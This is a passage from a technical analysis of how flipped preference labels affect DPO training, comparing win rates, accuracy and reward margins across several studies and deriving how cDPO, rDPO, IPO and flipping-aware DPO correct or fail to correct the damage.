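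SamPO, which *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes as a remedy for length bias, samples tokens to balance the two responses' contributions to the loss. In *BA-DPO*'s experiments on MultiPref, the growth in answer length was 38% larger under SamPO than under DPO for the smaller model and 7% larger for the bigger one. If adding up unequal numbers of tokens were the main cause of the growth, SamPO should have shortened the answers.

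This suggests the labels are the more important cause on this dataset. The evidence is indirect, because using fewer tokens also shrinks each margin for a given change in the policy. The model then has to move further from the reference to reach the same margin, which could lengthen its answers for a different reason.

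## Measuring the loss in win rate

Random flips are easy to inject, so most researchers measure their effect on generated text in the same way. They take a public preference dataset, reverse a chosen share of its training labels, and run DPO with all other settings unchanged. The trained policy answers held-out prompts, and a judge (a language model or a reward model) compares each answer with one from a stated baseline. The win rate is the share of prompts on which the policy's answer wins, and a tie usually counts as half a win.

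Luo and colleagues ran a well-controlled version of this experiment with Qwen2.5-1.5B and UltraFeedback, in which every method saw the training pairs in the same order. Each policy answered 2,000 prompts, always choosing the most probable next token, and Skywork-Reward-V2, an 8-billion-parameter reward model, picked the winner. The opponent was clean-label DPO (DPO trained without injected flips), so a policy that the flips had not harmed would score about 50%. Luo and colleagues trained three such opponents with different random seeds and averaged the results.

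Some researchers flip an exact share of the labels, and others flip each label with a fixed probability. The choice hardly matters in a large dataset. With 20,000 pairs and a flip probability of 20%, the number of flips typically varies by about 57, or 0.3% of the pairs.

### What each metric detects

Preference accuracy depends only on the sign of each reward margin, while the average margin also depends on the margins' sizes. Of the three metrics, only the win rate depends on generated text.

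Suppose a test set contains equal numbers of pairs with true gaps of 0.5, 1 and 4, and DPO has fitted every margin exactly. Suppose also that each prompt has only the two responses in its pair, that the reference model gives them equal probability, and that the judge never makes a mistake. The following values are calculations:

| Metric | Faithful labels | 20% random flips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Preference accuracy on honest test labels | 78% | 78% |
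| Average margin | 1.83 | 0.73 |
| Win rate against clean-label DPO, $\beta=1$ | 50% | 44.4% |
| Win rate against clean-label DPO, $\beta=0.1$ | 50% | 49.2% |

Accuracy stays at 78% because the implicit reward orders every pair correctly with or without the flips. The other 22% of the test labels are genuine minority preferences. The win rate falls because smaller margins make the policy choose the worse response more often. At $\beta=1$, the flips reduce how often it produces the better response from 78% to 67%. At $\beta=0.1$, it still produces the better response more than 98% of the time with the flips, so they lower the win rate very little.

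Accuracy can also miss damage because it tests the implicit reward on text that other models wrote. UltraFeedback's responses come from a range of language models, and the trained policy may write responses unlike any in the dataset. A policy whose implicit reward ranks the dataset's responses well can still assign too much probability to a poor answer that no annotator compared.

In Luo and colleagues' one-epoch runs, the win rate fell steadily as the flip rate rose, but accuracy did not fall. They conclude that accuracy does not track generation quality in their experiment. After two epochs, DPO and cDPO had the highest accuracies and the lowest win rates of the methods they tested.

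The average margin would show shrinkage that accuracy misses, but it is harder to interpret. A margin is beta times a change in log-odds, so margins from runs with different betas are not directly comparable. A small average margin could also come from unfinished training rather than flipped labels. Tracking the margin over time can distinguish the two, because it levels off early when flips limit its final size but is still rising when training is unfinished.

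Win rate also ignores how much better the winning answer is. If one policy's answers are slightly worse on every prompt, a perfectly accurate judge would rate them as losing every comparison. If the differences in quality between two policies' answers are normally distributed, a win rate of 34.5% means that the average difference is 0.4 standard deviations. We can't tell from the win rate whether a user would notice a difference of that size.

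### Plain DPO's results

Liang and colleagues tested random flips on three datasets with two base models, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B. They used UltraFeedback and Alpaca Comparison for dialogue, and TL;DR for summarising Reddit posts. GPT-4 judged the dialogue models' responses to the 805 AlpacaEval prompts against those of text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. It also judged the models' summaries of 500 posts against the dataset's preferred summaries.

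Liu and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset with about 26,900 training pairs, using its safety labels as the preferences. GPT-4.1 mini judged the model's answers, but Liu and colleagues do not say in the main text what those answers were compared with.

The win rates below are percentages for plain DPO. Luo and colleagues' figures are averages over three training seeds after two epochs, while the other two papers report a single number for each setting.

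| Study | Model and data | Opponent | 0% flips | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Luo and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B, UltraFeedback | Clean-label DPO | 50.0 | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 | – |
| Liu and colleagues | Pythia-2.8B, PKU-SafeRLHF | Not named in main text | 44.2 | 45.1 | 43.2 | 41.8 | – |
| Liang and colleagues | Mistral-7B, UltraFeedback | text-davinci-003 | 90.6 | – | 86.2 | – | 82.7 |
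| Liang and colleagues | Mistral-7B, Alpaca Comparison | text-davinci-003 | 69.8 | – | 68.3 | – | 65.8 |
| Liang and colleagues | Mistral-7B, TL;DR | Preferred summary | 63.0 | – | 56.8 | – | 49.6 |
| Liang and colleagues | Llama-2-7B, UltraFeedback | text-davinci-003 | 60.5 | – | 56.2 | – | 54.0 |
| Liang and colleagues | Llama-2-7B, Alpaca Comparison | text-davinci-003 | 51.1 | – | 46.1 | – | 44.7 |
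| Liang and colleagues | Llama-2-7B, TL;DR | Preferred summary | 56.8 | – | 42.4 | – | 35.2 |

The win rate ends lower than it starts in every row, but the drop varies widely. A 20% flip rate lowers the win rate by 1.1 points on PKU-SafeRLHF and by 14.4 points for Llama-2-7B on TL;DR.

One of these comparisons, for Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback, is not controlled. Its clean result is the published score of Zephyr-7B-β, which another team trained with DPO. Liang and colleagues trained the policies at 20% and 40% themselves, so differences between the two teams' training could account for part of the 4.4-point drop from 0 to 20%.

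Cho and colleagues flipped 5 to 30% of the labels and compared several robust methods with clean-label DPO, but they report no result for plain DPO trained on the flipped labels. Their experiments are still useful for assessing how much a win rate depends on the seed, the judge and the opponent.

### Slower training or the wrong direction

While the margins stay near zero, randomly flipping a fraction $e$ of the labels mainly slows training, to $1-2e$ times its speed on clean labels. Two epochs with 20% flips should therefore take the policy about as far as $2\times0.6=1.2$ epochs on clean labels.

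Luo and colleagues' results provide a way to check this. Against the same opponents, clean-label DPO had a win rate of 37.8% after one epoch and 50.0% after two. A straight line through these two points predicts the win rate for other amounts of clean training, and accuracy can be predicted the same way.

| Flip rate, two epochs | Equivalent clean epochs | Predicted win rate | Measured win rate | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
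| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 1.6 | 45.1% | 45.9% | 65.9% | 65.5% |
| 20% | 1.2 | 40.2% | 41.7% | 65.1% | 64.8% |
| 30% | 0.8 | 35.4% | 34.5% | 64.3% | 65.3% |

The predicted win rates are all within 1.5 points of the measured ones, so most of the loss in this experiment looks like lost training progress. The small beta of 0.01 makes that plausible, because it keeps the gradient weights of flipped and correct pairs similar for longer.

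Three flip rates in one experiment are limited evidence, though. Slower training also does not explain why accuracy after one epoch rose slightly with the flip rate. A direct test would compare a policy trained for 1.2 epochs on clean labels with one trained for two epochs with 20% of labels flipped. If the flips only slow training, the two policies should win about equally often.

Slower training cannot explain the TL;DR results for Llama-2-7B. If flipped labels only slowed training, three epochs with 20% flips would be equivalent to 1.8 epochs on clean labels. Linear interpolation between Liang and colleagues' clean-label win rates after one and two epochs would then predict a win rate of about 52.7%. The measured win rate was 39.2%, lower than after one epoch on the same flipped labels.

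This experiment used $\beta=0.5$, fifty times the value Luo and colleagues used, so flipped pairs could start to dominate the gradient much earlier. They also trained with LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to the model and leaves its original weights fixed. Using LoRA may have limited memorisation. The models and tasks also differ, so $\beta$ is only one possible cause.

The number of epochs also affects the reported win rates for TL;DR. Llama-2-7B's 42.4% at a 20% flip rate is from one epoch of training. Its 56.8% with clean labels is higher than the clean results after one or two epochs, so it probably comes from the third. Liang and colleagues seem to have reported the best epoch for each flip rate. On that basis, flipping 20% of the labels lowers the win rate by 14.4 points, but the loss is only 6.6 points if both policies train for one epoch.

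Both figures are correct. The larger one compares the best policies a developer could get from each set of labels if they knew when to stop training. The smaller one measures the effect of flips over a fixed amount of training. A paper should state which one it reports, because choosing the best epoch when training on noisy labels usually requires a clean validation set.

### Two older figures

Papers on noisy preferences often cite Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), *Impact of preference noise on the alignment performance of generative language models*, for a much steeper loss. Liang and colleagues, for example, cite it for the claim that a 10% increase in the noise rate "may lead to a 30% decrease" in DPO's win rate.

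This 30% decrease could be in percentage points or relative to the starting win rate. A policy that starts at 60% would drop to 30% in the first case and 42% in the second. The wording also omits the noise rate before the increase, which matters because accuracy can hold at low flip rates and then fall steeply near 50%.

Later results do not support a general rule that random flips lower the win rate by 30 points for every 10-point increase in the flip rate. Under that rule, a policy with a 50% win rate would fall below zero before the flip rate reached 20%. In Luo and colleagues' experiment, the largest loss over any 10-point increase was 7.2 points, between 20% and 30% flips. Flips that depend on the content of the pair can do more damage. In Xu and colleagues' experiment on HH_Golden, raising the rate of such flips from 0% to 10% lowered the win rate by 53 points.

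The other older result comes from the paper that introduced rDPO, in which Chowdhury and colleagues tested DPO on IMDb film reviews. With 40% of labels flipped, plain DPO reached a mean reward of 0.88, against a benchmark of 0.99. A difference in mean reward does not determine a win rate, so we can't conclude that the loss in win rate was small, even though this gap looks small for such a high flip rate.

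The IMDb result shows that flips lowered the reward, but the size of the drop cannot be compared with the win rates in the table, because the same gap in mean reward can correspond to different win rates. If every generated review scored either 0 or 1, a gap of 0.11 in the mean would correspond to a win rate of 44.5% against the better policy, with ties counting as half. If every review instead scored exactly 0.11 lower than the better policy's review, the win rate would be zero.

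### The opponent and the starting point

The same decline in quality lowers the win rate by fewer points against an opponent that the policy beats easily than against an equal one. This follows if the log-odds of winning equal the difference between two policies' strengths, as in the Bradley-Terry model. In Luo and colleagues' experiment, flipping 30% of the labels lowered the log-odds by 0.64, which took the win rate from 50.0% to 34.5%. Under this model, the same decline would take a win rate of 90.6% only to 83.5%, a loss of about 7 points instead of 15.5.

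In Liang and colleagues' results, Mistral-7B's win rate fell by 3.5 points on UltraFeedback and 2.5 points on Alpaca Comparison when the share of flipped labels rose from 20% to 40%. In log-odds, the UltraFeedback loss is more than twice as large, at 0.27 compared with 0.11. It looks small in percentage points because the policy still wins more than 80% of its comparisons with text-davinci-003.

Measuring the loss in log-odds also changes the comparison between one and two epochs of training in Luo and colleagues' experiment. At a flip rate of 20%, the loss was 7.7 points after one epoch and 8.3 after two, but in log-odds the losses were both about 0.34. At a flip rate of 30%, the second epoch increased the loss in log-odds from 0.53 to 0.64.

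When two methods are trained on the same flipped labels and compared with each other, the win rate measures the difference between them at that flip rate. Cho and colleagues compared their method with DPO in this way on Nectar-60k, using Qwen2.5-7B. Its mean win rate rose from 50.0% without injected flips to 56.5% at 20% flips and 72.3% at 30%. The method's answers did not necessarily improve as more labels were flipped, because the DPO model was also changing. DPO's own loss from the flips could be larger or smaller than these figures suggest.

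How much DPO can lose also depends on how much it gained from clean labels. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, Pythia-2.8B had a win rate of 41.1% after supervised fine-tuning and 44.2% after DPO on clean labels, a gain of only 3.2 points. With 30% of the labels flipped, the win rate after DPO was 41.8%, a loss of 2.4 points, or about three quarters of the gain.

Liu and colleagues also measured attack success rate, the share of harmful prompts that got an unsafe answer, with two safety classifiers:

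| Classifier | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO, 0% flips | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MD-Judge | 71.3% | 57.1% | 60.8% | 66.3% | 69.1% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard | 26.3% | 19.2% | 17.4% | 23.9% | 25.2% |

The two classifiers give very different estimates of how many answers are unsafe, but on both, flipping 30% of the labels removed about 84% of DPO's improvement over supervised fine-tuning. Flipping 20% removed about two thirds. Win rate alone would have shown almost no effect from flips on this dataset.

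The relative loss on UltraFeedback appears to be smaller. Cho and colleagues found that the supervised model Luo and colleagues started from won only 21.6% of comparisons with one-epoch DPO. Adding the log-odds from the two studies suggests that it would win about 14% of comparisons with two-epoch DPO. Measured in log-odds, flipping 30% of the labels removed roughly 36% of DPO's total gain. The estimate is rough, and the true share would be higher if Cho and colleagues trained their DPO policy on more pairs than Luo and colleagues did.

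The loss in win rate also depends on the quality of the responses in the dataset. Cho and colleagues found that models trained on HH-RLHF eventually got worse with every method they used, because the dataset's older responses were worse than those the supervised model could already write. On such data, flips that slow training could even raise the final win rate by keeping the policy closer to its starting point.

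### Judge error

If a judge picks the wrong answer on a random share $j$ of the prompts, a true win rate $W$ becomes

$$j+(1-2j)W$$

This is the formula for random flips with the judge in place of the annotator. A judge that is wrong 20% of the time would turn a true win rate of 34.5% into 40.7%, making the loss look about 6 points smaller than the true 15.5. More prompts would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this bias towards 50%.

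The choice of judge can change the measured win rate considerably. Cho and colleagues used both the Skywork reward model and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to compare their method with DPO on the 80 prompts of the Vicuna benchmark. Their method's win rate was 76.9% with the reward model as judge and 61.3% with Claude. For Liang and colleagues' method, the two figures were 71.9% and 55.0%.

These policies all trained on labels without injected flips, so injected flips cannot explain the gap between judges. The gap also does not show which judge is more accurate, because the reward model could be exaggerating the differences or Claude could be missing real ones. Part of the disagreement between studies could come from the judges, and a new study could measure that part by running two judges on the same answers.

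A judge that shares the annotator's bias can overstate the damage from flipped labels. GPT-4 scored the responses in UltraFeedback and Alpaca Comparison, and it also judged Liang and colleagues' policies. If GPT-4 mistakenly favours long answers, both the training labels and the test results are biased towards length. Random flips weaken what the policy learns about length, along with everything else it learns. GPT-4 would then count shorter answers as part of the damage, even where they were better.

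### Seeds and small test sets

Two training runs on the same clean labels can also differ by several points in win rate. Cho and colleagues trained DPO on UltraFeedback with three seeds, 42 to 44, and compared all three policies with the seed-42 policy. The average win rate was 47.6% on AlpacaEval 2, 46.9% on UltraFeedback prompts and 41.3% on Vicuna. The seed-42 policy must score 50% against itself, so the other two averaged about 46%, 45% and 37% on the same three prompt sets.

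On UltraFeedback prompts, a change of seed lowered the win rate about as much as 10% flips did in Luo and colleagues' experiment. The seed-42 run was probably an unusually strong opponent, which would lower every score measured against it. Luo and colleagues avoided much of this problem by averaging over three opponents. The standard deviation across their training seeds was between 0.2 and 1.8 points at each flip rate, so the overall decline they measured is much larger than the variation between runs.

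The number of prompts also limits precision. For a win rate near 50%, the standard error from the choice of prompts is about 1.1 points with 2,000 prompts, 1.8 with 805, 2.2 with 500 and 5.6 with 80. Mistral-7B's loss of 1.5 points on Alpaca Comparison at a 20% flip rate is therefore too small to distinguish from chance in a single run. Llama-2-7B's loss of 14.4 points on TL;DR is large enough to distinguish from chance, although its size is debatable because it depends on the choice of epoch.

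The same caution applies to the rise from 44.2% to 45.1% in Liu and colleagues' experiment at a 10% flip rate. One safety classifier flagged fewer unsafe answers at that rate, and the other flagged more. The reported attack rates are all consistent with a test of 798 prompts, which would give standard errors of about 1.4 to 1.8 points. The changes at 10% could therefore be due to chance, but the increases at 30% are much larger.

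### Errors already in the data

In clean-label DPO, "clean" means only that nobody injected flips. Cho and colleagues found that the Skywork reward model's rankings differed from the dataset's labels on 22.9% of 8,000 held-out UltraFeedback pairs. These differences are not necessarily label errors, but a policy that followed the original labels perfectly would still lose some comparisons judged by Skywork.

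Label errors already in a dataset can make injected flips look more or less harmful. Consider a prompt with two responses that are equally probable under the reference model and have a true reward gap of 2, at $\beta=0.5$. With no flipped labels, the policy learns to produce the better response 98.2% of the time, and randomly flipping 20% of the labels lowers this to 87.8%. If 20% of the labels were already flipped, the policy would start at 87.8%, and randomly flipping another 20% would lower it to 75.5%. The injected flips therefore reduce the rate by 10.4 percentage points in the first dataset and 12.3 in the second.

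The loss is larger in the noisier dataset because the policy trained on the cleaner one was almost certain to choose the better response before the flips were injected, so it could lose some of its margin with little effect on its win rate. With a gap of 0.2 and $\beta=0.1$, the policy has no such margin to spare. The same injected flips then lower the win rate by about 11 points when the other labels are faithful and 10 when 20% of them are already flipped. These figures assume unlimited labels and converged training, but they show that we can't determine from an audit of the original labels alone whether an experiment understates or overstates the loss in win rate.

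### Beta left fixed

As far as is known, none of these experiments retuned beta for plain DPO at each flip rate. Luo and colleagues used 0.01 throughout. Liang and colleagues chose between 0.1 and 0.5 on data without injected flips, picked 0.1 for dialogue and 0.5 for summaries, and kept those values at 20% and 40% flips. Liu and colleagues don't mention retuning when they describe their flip test.

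Liang and colleagues searched for the best assumed flip rate for cDPO and rDPO at each noise level, so they could adjust these losses to the flips. They kept plain DPO at the beta that suited clean labels.

Flipped labels can act like a larger beta, so if beta is held fixed, the measured loss in win rate includes some loss that retuning could recover. How much depends on how far training has gone. If the reward margins have settled, a smaller beta lets the policy move further from the reference model for the same margin. If training stops while the margins are still near zero, as it probably did in Luo and colleagues' runs, the policy has not yet moved as far as beta allows, and a higher learning rate or more steps would be a more natural remedy than a smaller beta.

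Researchers could separate these effects by tuning beta, the learning rate and the number of epochs on a clean validation set at every flip rate, including zero. Any remaining gap in win rate between the best policy trained on flipped labels and the best one trained on clean labels would be harm that tuning these settings could not undo. Researchers could also record each policy's KL divergence from the reference model and compare win rates at equal divergence. If the win rates match, the flips have mostly slowed the policy's movement away from the reference model, but if the policy trained on flipped labels has a lower win rate, they have also changed the direction of that movement.

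## What corrected losses restore and what they leave

cDPO and rDPO are two versions of the DPO loss designed for data with random flips. Each needs an assumed flip rate $a$, and each combines DPO's loss on the recorded label with its loss on the reversed label. cDPO adds the second loss and rDPO subtracts it. If random flips do their damage by shrinking reward margins, rDPO should repair some of it and cDPO should make it worse.

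### Smoothing shrinks the margin a second time

Let $v$ be the implicit reward margin in favour of the recorded winner. The cDPO loss, which Chowdhury and colleagues credit to a 2023 note by Eric Mitchell, is

$$-(1-a)\log\sigma(v)-a\log\sigma(-v)$$

Each label counts as $1-a$ of a vote for the recorded winner and $a$ of a vote for the loser. If the dataset records $y_1$ as preferred with probability $q$, its share of the votes becomes $a+(1-2a)q$. This is the formula for random flips again, applied to labels that already contain flips. The flips multiplied the lead of $y_1$ by $1-2e$, and smoothing multiplies it by $1-2a$. With $a=e$, the margin $u$ settles where

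$$\tanh\frac{u}{2}=(1-2e)^2\tanh\frac{D}{2}$$

At a flip rate of 20%, a true gap of 2 becomes 0.56, against 0.99 for DPO. The ceiling falls from 1.39 to 0.75.

Smoothing is useful because it limits memorisation. The margin of an isolated pair keeps growing under DPO, but under cDPO it stops at $\log\frac{1-a}{a}$ (1.39 for $a=0.2$), whether the label is right or wrong.

### rDPO restores the gap if the flip rate is known

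The rDPO loss is

$$\frac{-(1-a)\log\sigma(v)+a\log\sigma(-v)}{1-2a}$$

To find its minimum, average it over the labels on one pair. The term $-\log\sigma(u)$ gets a coefficient of $(1-a)q/(1-2a)$ from the labels for $y_1$ and $-a(1-q)/(1-2a)$ from the labels for $y_2$. Together these make

$$\frac{q-a}{1-2a}$$

When $a=e$, the coefficients of $-\log\sigma(u)$ and $-\log\sigma(-u)$ are $p$ and $1-p$, because $q=e+(1-2e)p$. The expected loss therefore equals DPO's expected loss on unflipped labels, and the margin settles at $D$ for both large and small gaps.

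If rDPO is given the wrong flip rate, it multiplies the true lead by $(1-2e)/(1-2a)$. The table gives the resulting margins when 20% of the labels are flipped, assuming unlimited labels and independent margins.

| True gap | DPO | cDPO, $a=0.2$ | rDPO, $a=0.1$ | rDPO, $a=0.2$ | rDPO, $a=0.3$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.72 | 1.00 | 1.71 |
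| 2 | 0.99 | 0.56 | 1.30 | 2.00 | infinite |
| 4 | 1.32 | 0.72 | 1.83 | 4.00 | infinite |

If the assumed flip rate is too low, the correction leaves some of the shrinkage in place. Assuming too high a rate is more dangerous, because the corrected lead can exceed 100%, and then no finite margin minimises the loss. At $a=0.3$, this happens for every gap above 1.61.

Developers rarely know the flip rate. Chowdhury and colleagues tried four assumed rates on HH-RLHF, from 0.1 to 0.4, and found that 0.1 gave the best preference accuracy. This is weak evidence of how many labels are wrong, because preference accuracy depends only on the signs of the margins, and at the optimum the assumed rate changes their sizes but not their signs. Any difference in accuracy must come from limited data, unfinished training or the constraints that link the margins.

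### The predicted order appears in the measurements

Luo and colleagues gave both corrected losses the true injected flip rate in their UltraFeedback experiment. The win rates below are against clean-label DPO after two epochs, and the accuracies are measured on held-out pairs without injected flips.

| Flip rate | Win rate, DPO | Win rate, cDPO | Win rate, rDPO | Accuracy, DPO | Accuracy, cDPO | Accuracy, rDPO |
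| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 45.9% | 43.9% | 49.4% | 65.5% | 65.6% | 65.3% |
| 20% | 41.7% | 36.6% | 46.6% | 64.8% | 66.0% | 64.2% |
| 30% | 34.5% | 29.9% | 40.0% | 65.3% | 66.9% | 64.3% |

cDPO did worse than DPO at every flip rate and rDPO did better, as the margins predict. But rDPO recovered about 85% of the lost win rate at 10% flips, 59% at 20% and only 35% at 30%.

Qu and colleagues found the same order with Llama-2-7B. They compared each method with DPO trained on the same flipped labels, using 800 prompts and GPT-5.1 as the judge. Their headline win rates do not count ties, which makes cDPO's 14% on TL;DR at 20% flips look disastrous, although about half of those comparisons were ties. Counting a tie as half a win gives these figures:

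| Method | TL;DR, 20% flips | 30% | 40% | HH-RLHF, 20% flips | 30% | 40% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| cDPO | 39% | 38% | 43% | 40% | 40% | 45% |
| IPO | 29% | 36% | 43% | 33% | 38% | 44% |
| rDPO | 66% | 71% | 71% | 63% | 66% | 61% |

cDPO gets closer to 50% at the highest flip rate because DPO itself has little left to lose. At 40% flips, DPO keeps a fifth of a small gap and cDPO keeps a twenty-fifth, so both policies stay near the reference model and often write equally good answers. The share of ties between them on TL;DR rose from 50% at 20% flips to 63% at 40%.

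The IMDb test by Chowdhury and colleagues is the most favourable to rDPO. With 40% of labels flipped, rDPO's mean reward after 1,000 steps was 0.99, the same as for DPO on clean labels. DPO on the flipped labels reached 0.88 and cDPO 0.83. Every pair had a clear winner, because a sentiment classifier supplied the rewards and Chowdhury and colleagues discarded pairs whose rewards differed by less than 0.1. All the pairs also concerned one quality, positive sentiment, so the flips could average out over thousands of labels. A loss that keeps widening the margin between responses does well here because there is no real disagreement about which response is better to limit that margin.

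### Why rDPO recovers only part of the loss

Errors already in UltraFeedback cannot explain the shortfall in Luo and colleagues' experiment, because rDPO with the injected flip rate restores each lead to its value in the original dataset, and the opponent was trained on that same dataset. However, rDPO's unbiasedness holds only on average over many labels, and a language model trains on one label per pair.

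Averaging over labels hides the variance. Under DPO, flipping a label changes the pair's gradient by $\nabla_\theta u$. Under rDPO it changes the gradient by $\nabla_\theta u/(1-2a)$, which is 2.5 times as much at a flip rate of 30%. At the first step, rDPO restores the average gradient to its clean size, but it enlarges the random error by the same factor. The ratio of signal to noise stays where the flips left it. (The sample bound for rDPO has the same factor of $1-2e$ in it.)

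Chowdhury and colleagues calculate the variance of the loss before it is divided by $1-2a$. With $a=e$ and a fixed true preference, this variance is $e(1-e)$ times the squared difference between the losses on the two possible labels. That difference is $-u$, so the variance is $e(1-e)u^2$. They bound the variance by assuming that the network's outputs are bounded. Without such an assumption, it grows without limit as the model becomes more confident.

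The gradient weights show what happens on a memorised pair. If $\zeta=\sigma(-v)$ is DPO's weight, cDPO's weight is $\zeta-a$ and rDPO's is $\zeta+\frac{a}{1-2a}$. At $a=0.2$:

| Margin for the recorded winner | DPO | cDPO | rDPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −3 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 1.29 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.05 | −0.15 | 0.38 |

Once the model has fitted a label, DPO nearly stops training on it and cDPO starts to undo the fit, but rDPO's weight never falls below 0.33. rDPO's loss also has no lower limit, because as $v$ grows, $-\log\sigma(v)$ goes to zero and $\log\sigma(-v)$ approaches $-v$, so the loss approaches $-\frac{a}{1-2a}v$. A model that memorises every recorded label, right or wrong, can therefore keep lowering rDPO's training loss indefinitely.

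Opposing labels on the same or similar pairs prevent this, because lowering the loss on one label then raises it by more on another. An isolated pair lacks this protection. With the step size $h$ used earlier, its margin reaches 3 after about $22/h$ steps under DPO and $5.8/h$ under rDPO. Reaching 10 takes about $22{,}000/h$ steps under DPO and $26/h$ under rDPO.

Luo and colleagues' accuracies fit this account. cDPO, which resists memorisation, had the highest accuracy at every flip rate, and rDPO had the lowest. The differences are tiny at 10% flips, but at 30% cDPO leads rDPO by 2.6 points, well beyond the variation between seeds. The win rates are in exactly the reverse order. Part of rDPO's advantage in win rate may therefore come from moving the policy further from the reference rather than from a better reward.

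After one epoch, the three losses gave similar win rates. At each flip rate, rDPO's win rate was at most 0.5 points above DPO's, and cDPO's was 0.6 to 0.9 points below it. While margins are near zero, the three gradients differ only by a constant factor. Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, cancels such a factor because it divides each step by the typical size of recent gradients. If Luo and colleagues used an optimiser of this kind, neither correction could do much until the margins had grown. Qu and colleagues saw a clear benefit from rDPO within one epoch, so this delay does not always occur. A larger beta would shorten it, but the two studies also differ in model and tasks.

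### IPO shrinks every margin by the same factor

IPO replaces the logistic loss with a squared one. In the form that Chowdhury and colleagues use, the loss is $(v-\tfrac12)^2$. Its average over the labels on a pair is $q(u-\tfrac12)^2+(1-q)(u+\tfrac12)^2$, which is lowest at

$$u=\frac{2q-1}{2}=(1-2e)\,\frac{2p-1}{2}$$

IPO's optimal margin is half the difference between the two responses' win probabilities, so random flips at rate $e$ multiply every margin by $1-2e$. Clear-cut preferences therefore lose the same proportion of their margin as close ones, whereas under DPO they lose the most. At 20% flips, a true reward gap of 2 gives a margin of 0.23 instead of 0.38, and a gap of 4 gives 0.29 instead of 0.48. Changing $\beta$ to $(1-2e)\beta$ restores the clean policy for all pairs at once, which no single $\beta$ can do for DPO.

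With unlimited labels, random flips can't change the order in which IPO ranks any two responses, even when comparisons share rewards. Under IPO's squared loss, the best compromise between conflicting margins is proportional to the margins set by the labels, so multiplying all of them by 0.6 multiplies the compromise by 0.6. The same is true of a log-linear policy.

The drawback of this stability is that IPO can misrank answers even on clean data, because its margin is not the true reward gap. Suppose the four answers A, B, C and D have rewards of 4, 3, 1 and 0, and the data compares A with D, B with C, and C with D. DPO ranks A above B with faithful labels and reverses them when 20% are flipped. IPO ranks B above A even with faithful labels, because it puts A above D by 0.48 and B above D by $0.38+0.23=0.61$. The order is still wrong after the flips.

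The proportional shrinkage has not made IPO competitive at a given flip rate. Its mean reward in the IMDb test was 0.82 at 40% flips, and it did worse than DPO at every flip rate in Qu and colleagues' comparison. IPO's smaller target margin may be the reason. For a true reward gap of 2, the target with clean labels is 0.38 under IPO and 2 under DPO, so at the same beta IPO changes the policy's log-odds about a fifth as much. A fair test of IPO's robustness would tune beta separately for each loss.

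### One flip rate cannot correct a bias

Take the earlier example of length bias, in which only labels for the shorter response flip, at a rate of 30%. On equally good pairs, the average flip rate is 15% and the longer response has a recorded lead of 0.30. Suppose a developer measures the average rate and gives it to rDPO. rDPO divides the lead by $1-2\times0.15=0.7$, which makes it 0.43, and the margin becomes

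$$\log\frac{1+0.43}{1-0.43}\approx\log 2.5=0.92$$

DPO's spurious margin was 0.62, and the correction makes this bias about 50% larger. At $\beta=0.1$, the policy's odds of writing the longer of two equally good responses rise by a factor of about 9,500 with the correction, compared with 490 under DPO.

For any true preference $p$ for the longer response, the corrected lead is $(2p-1)+0.43$. rDPO removes the shrinkage but keeps the added bias toward the longer response and enlarges it. When the longer response's true reward margin exceeds 1.3, the lead exceeds 1 and the learned margin has no finite optimum. cDPO with the same assumed flip rate lowers the spurious margin to 0.43, but only because it shrinks all margins.

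Neither cDPO nor rDPO changes which response wins. cDPO multiplies every recorded lead by $1-2a$, and rDPO multiplies it by $1/(1-2a)$. Both factors are positive, so a margin that had the wrong sign under DPO keeps it if nothing else constrains that margin. Fixing the sign requires a correction that accounts for the direction of the errors. In this example, it would estimate $p$ as $(q-0.3)/0.7$, which gives 0.5 for $q=0.65$. Qu and colleagues derive the equivalent correction as a pair of weights. When the two responses are equally good, labels for the longer one would need about 54% of the weight of labels for the shorter one. This ratio changes with the true gap between the responses, so a fixed discount on long winners would not correct every pair.

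Xu and colleagues injected content-dependent flips, which provide a partial test. Their rule reversed every label on the selected pairs, so the recorded lead had the wrong sign there, and no uniform correction should restore the correct sign. The table averages Pythia-1B's results over flip rates of 10, 20, 30 and 40%. The last row shows their own method, which estimates a separate flip rate for each pair.

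| Method | HH_Golden accuracy | HH_Golden win rate | UltraFeedback accuracy | UltraFeedback win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPO | 77.2% | 28.0% | 56.9% | 61.4% |
| cDPO | 77.5% | 51.5% | 58.0% | 66.9% |
| rDPO | 78.8% | 62.1% | 58.0% | 56.8% |
| Flipping-aware DPO | 98.8% | 84.5% | 69.7% | 68.7% |

Both uniform corrections, cDPO and rDPO, left average accuracy within 2 points of DPO's. On HH_Golden, however, rDPO was about 4 points ahead of DPO at 20% flips and 2 points behind at 40%. In win rate, rDPO beat cDPO on HH_Golden but lost to both cDPO and plain DPO on UltraFeedback. With Llama-3.1-8B on UltraFeedback, neither correction changed accuracy by more than 1.4 points.

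### Giving each pair its own flip rate

Flipping-aware DPO leaves the labels alone and applies the flips to the model's prediction. For a pair with flip rate $e$, its loss is

$$-\log\left[(1-e)\sigma(v)+e\,\sigma(-v)\right]$$

The expected loss is lowest when the prediction, after accounting for flips, equals $q$. This requires $e+(1-2e)\sigma(u)=e+(1-2e)p$, so $\sigma(u)=p$ and the margin again equals the true gap. Chowdhury and colleagues consider this loss with a single flip rate but set it aside because it is a biased estimate of the clean loss, although this bias does not move the minimum. In Luo and colleagues' simulations with random flips, this loss had a lower relative error than rDPO at every flip rate, for example 0.404 against 0.436 at 30%.

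It also handles contradictions differently. DPO's weight is multiplied by

$$\frac{(1-2e)\,\sigma(v)}{(1-2e)\,\sigma(v)+e}$$

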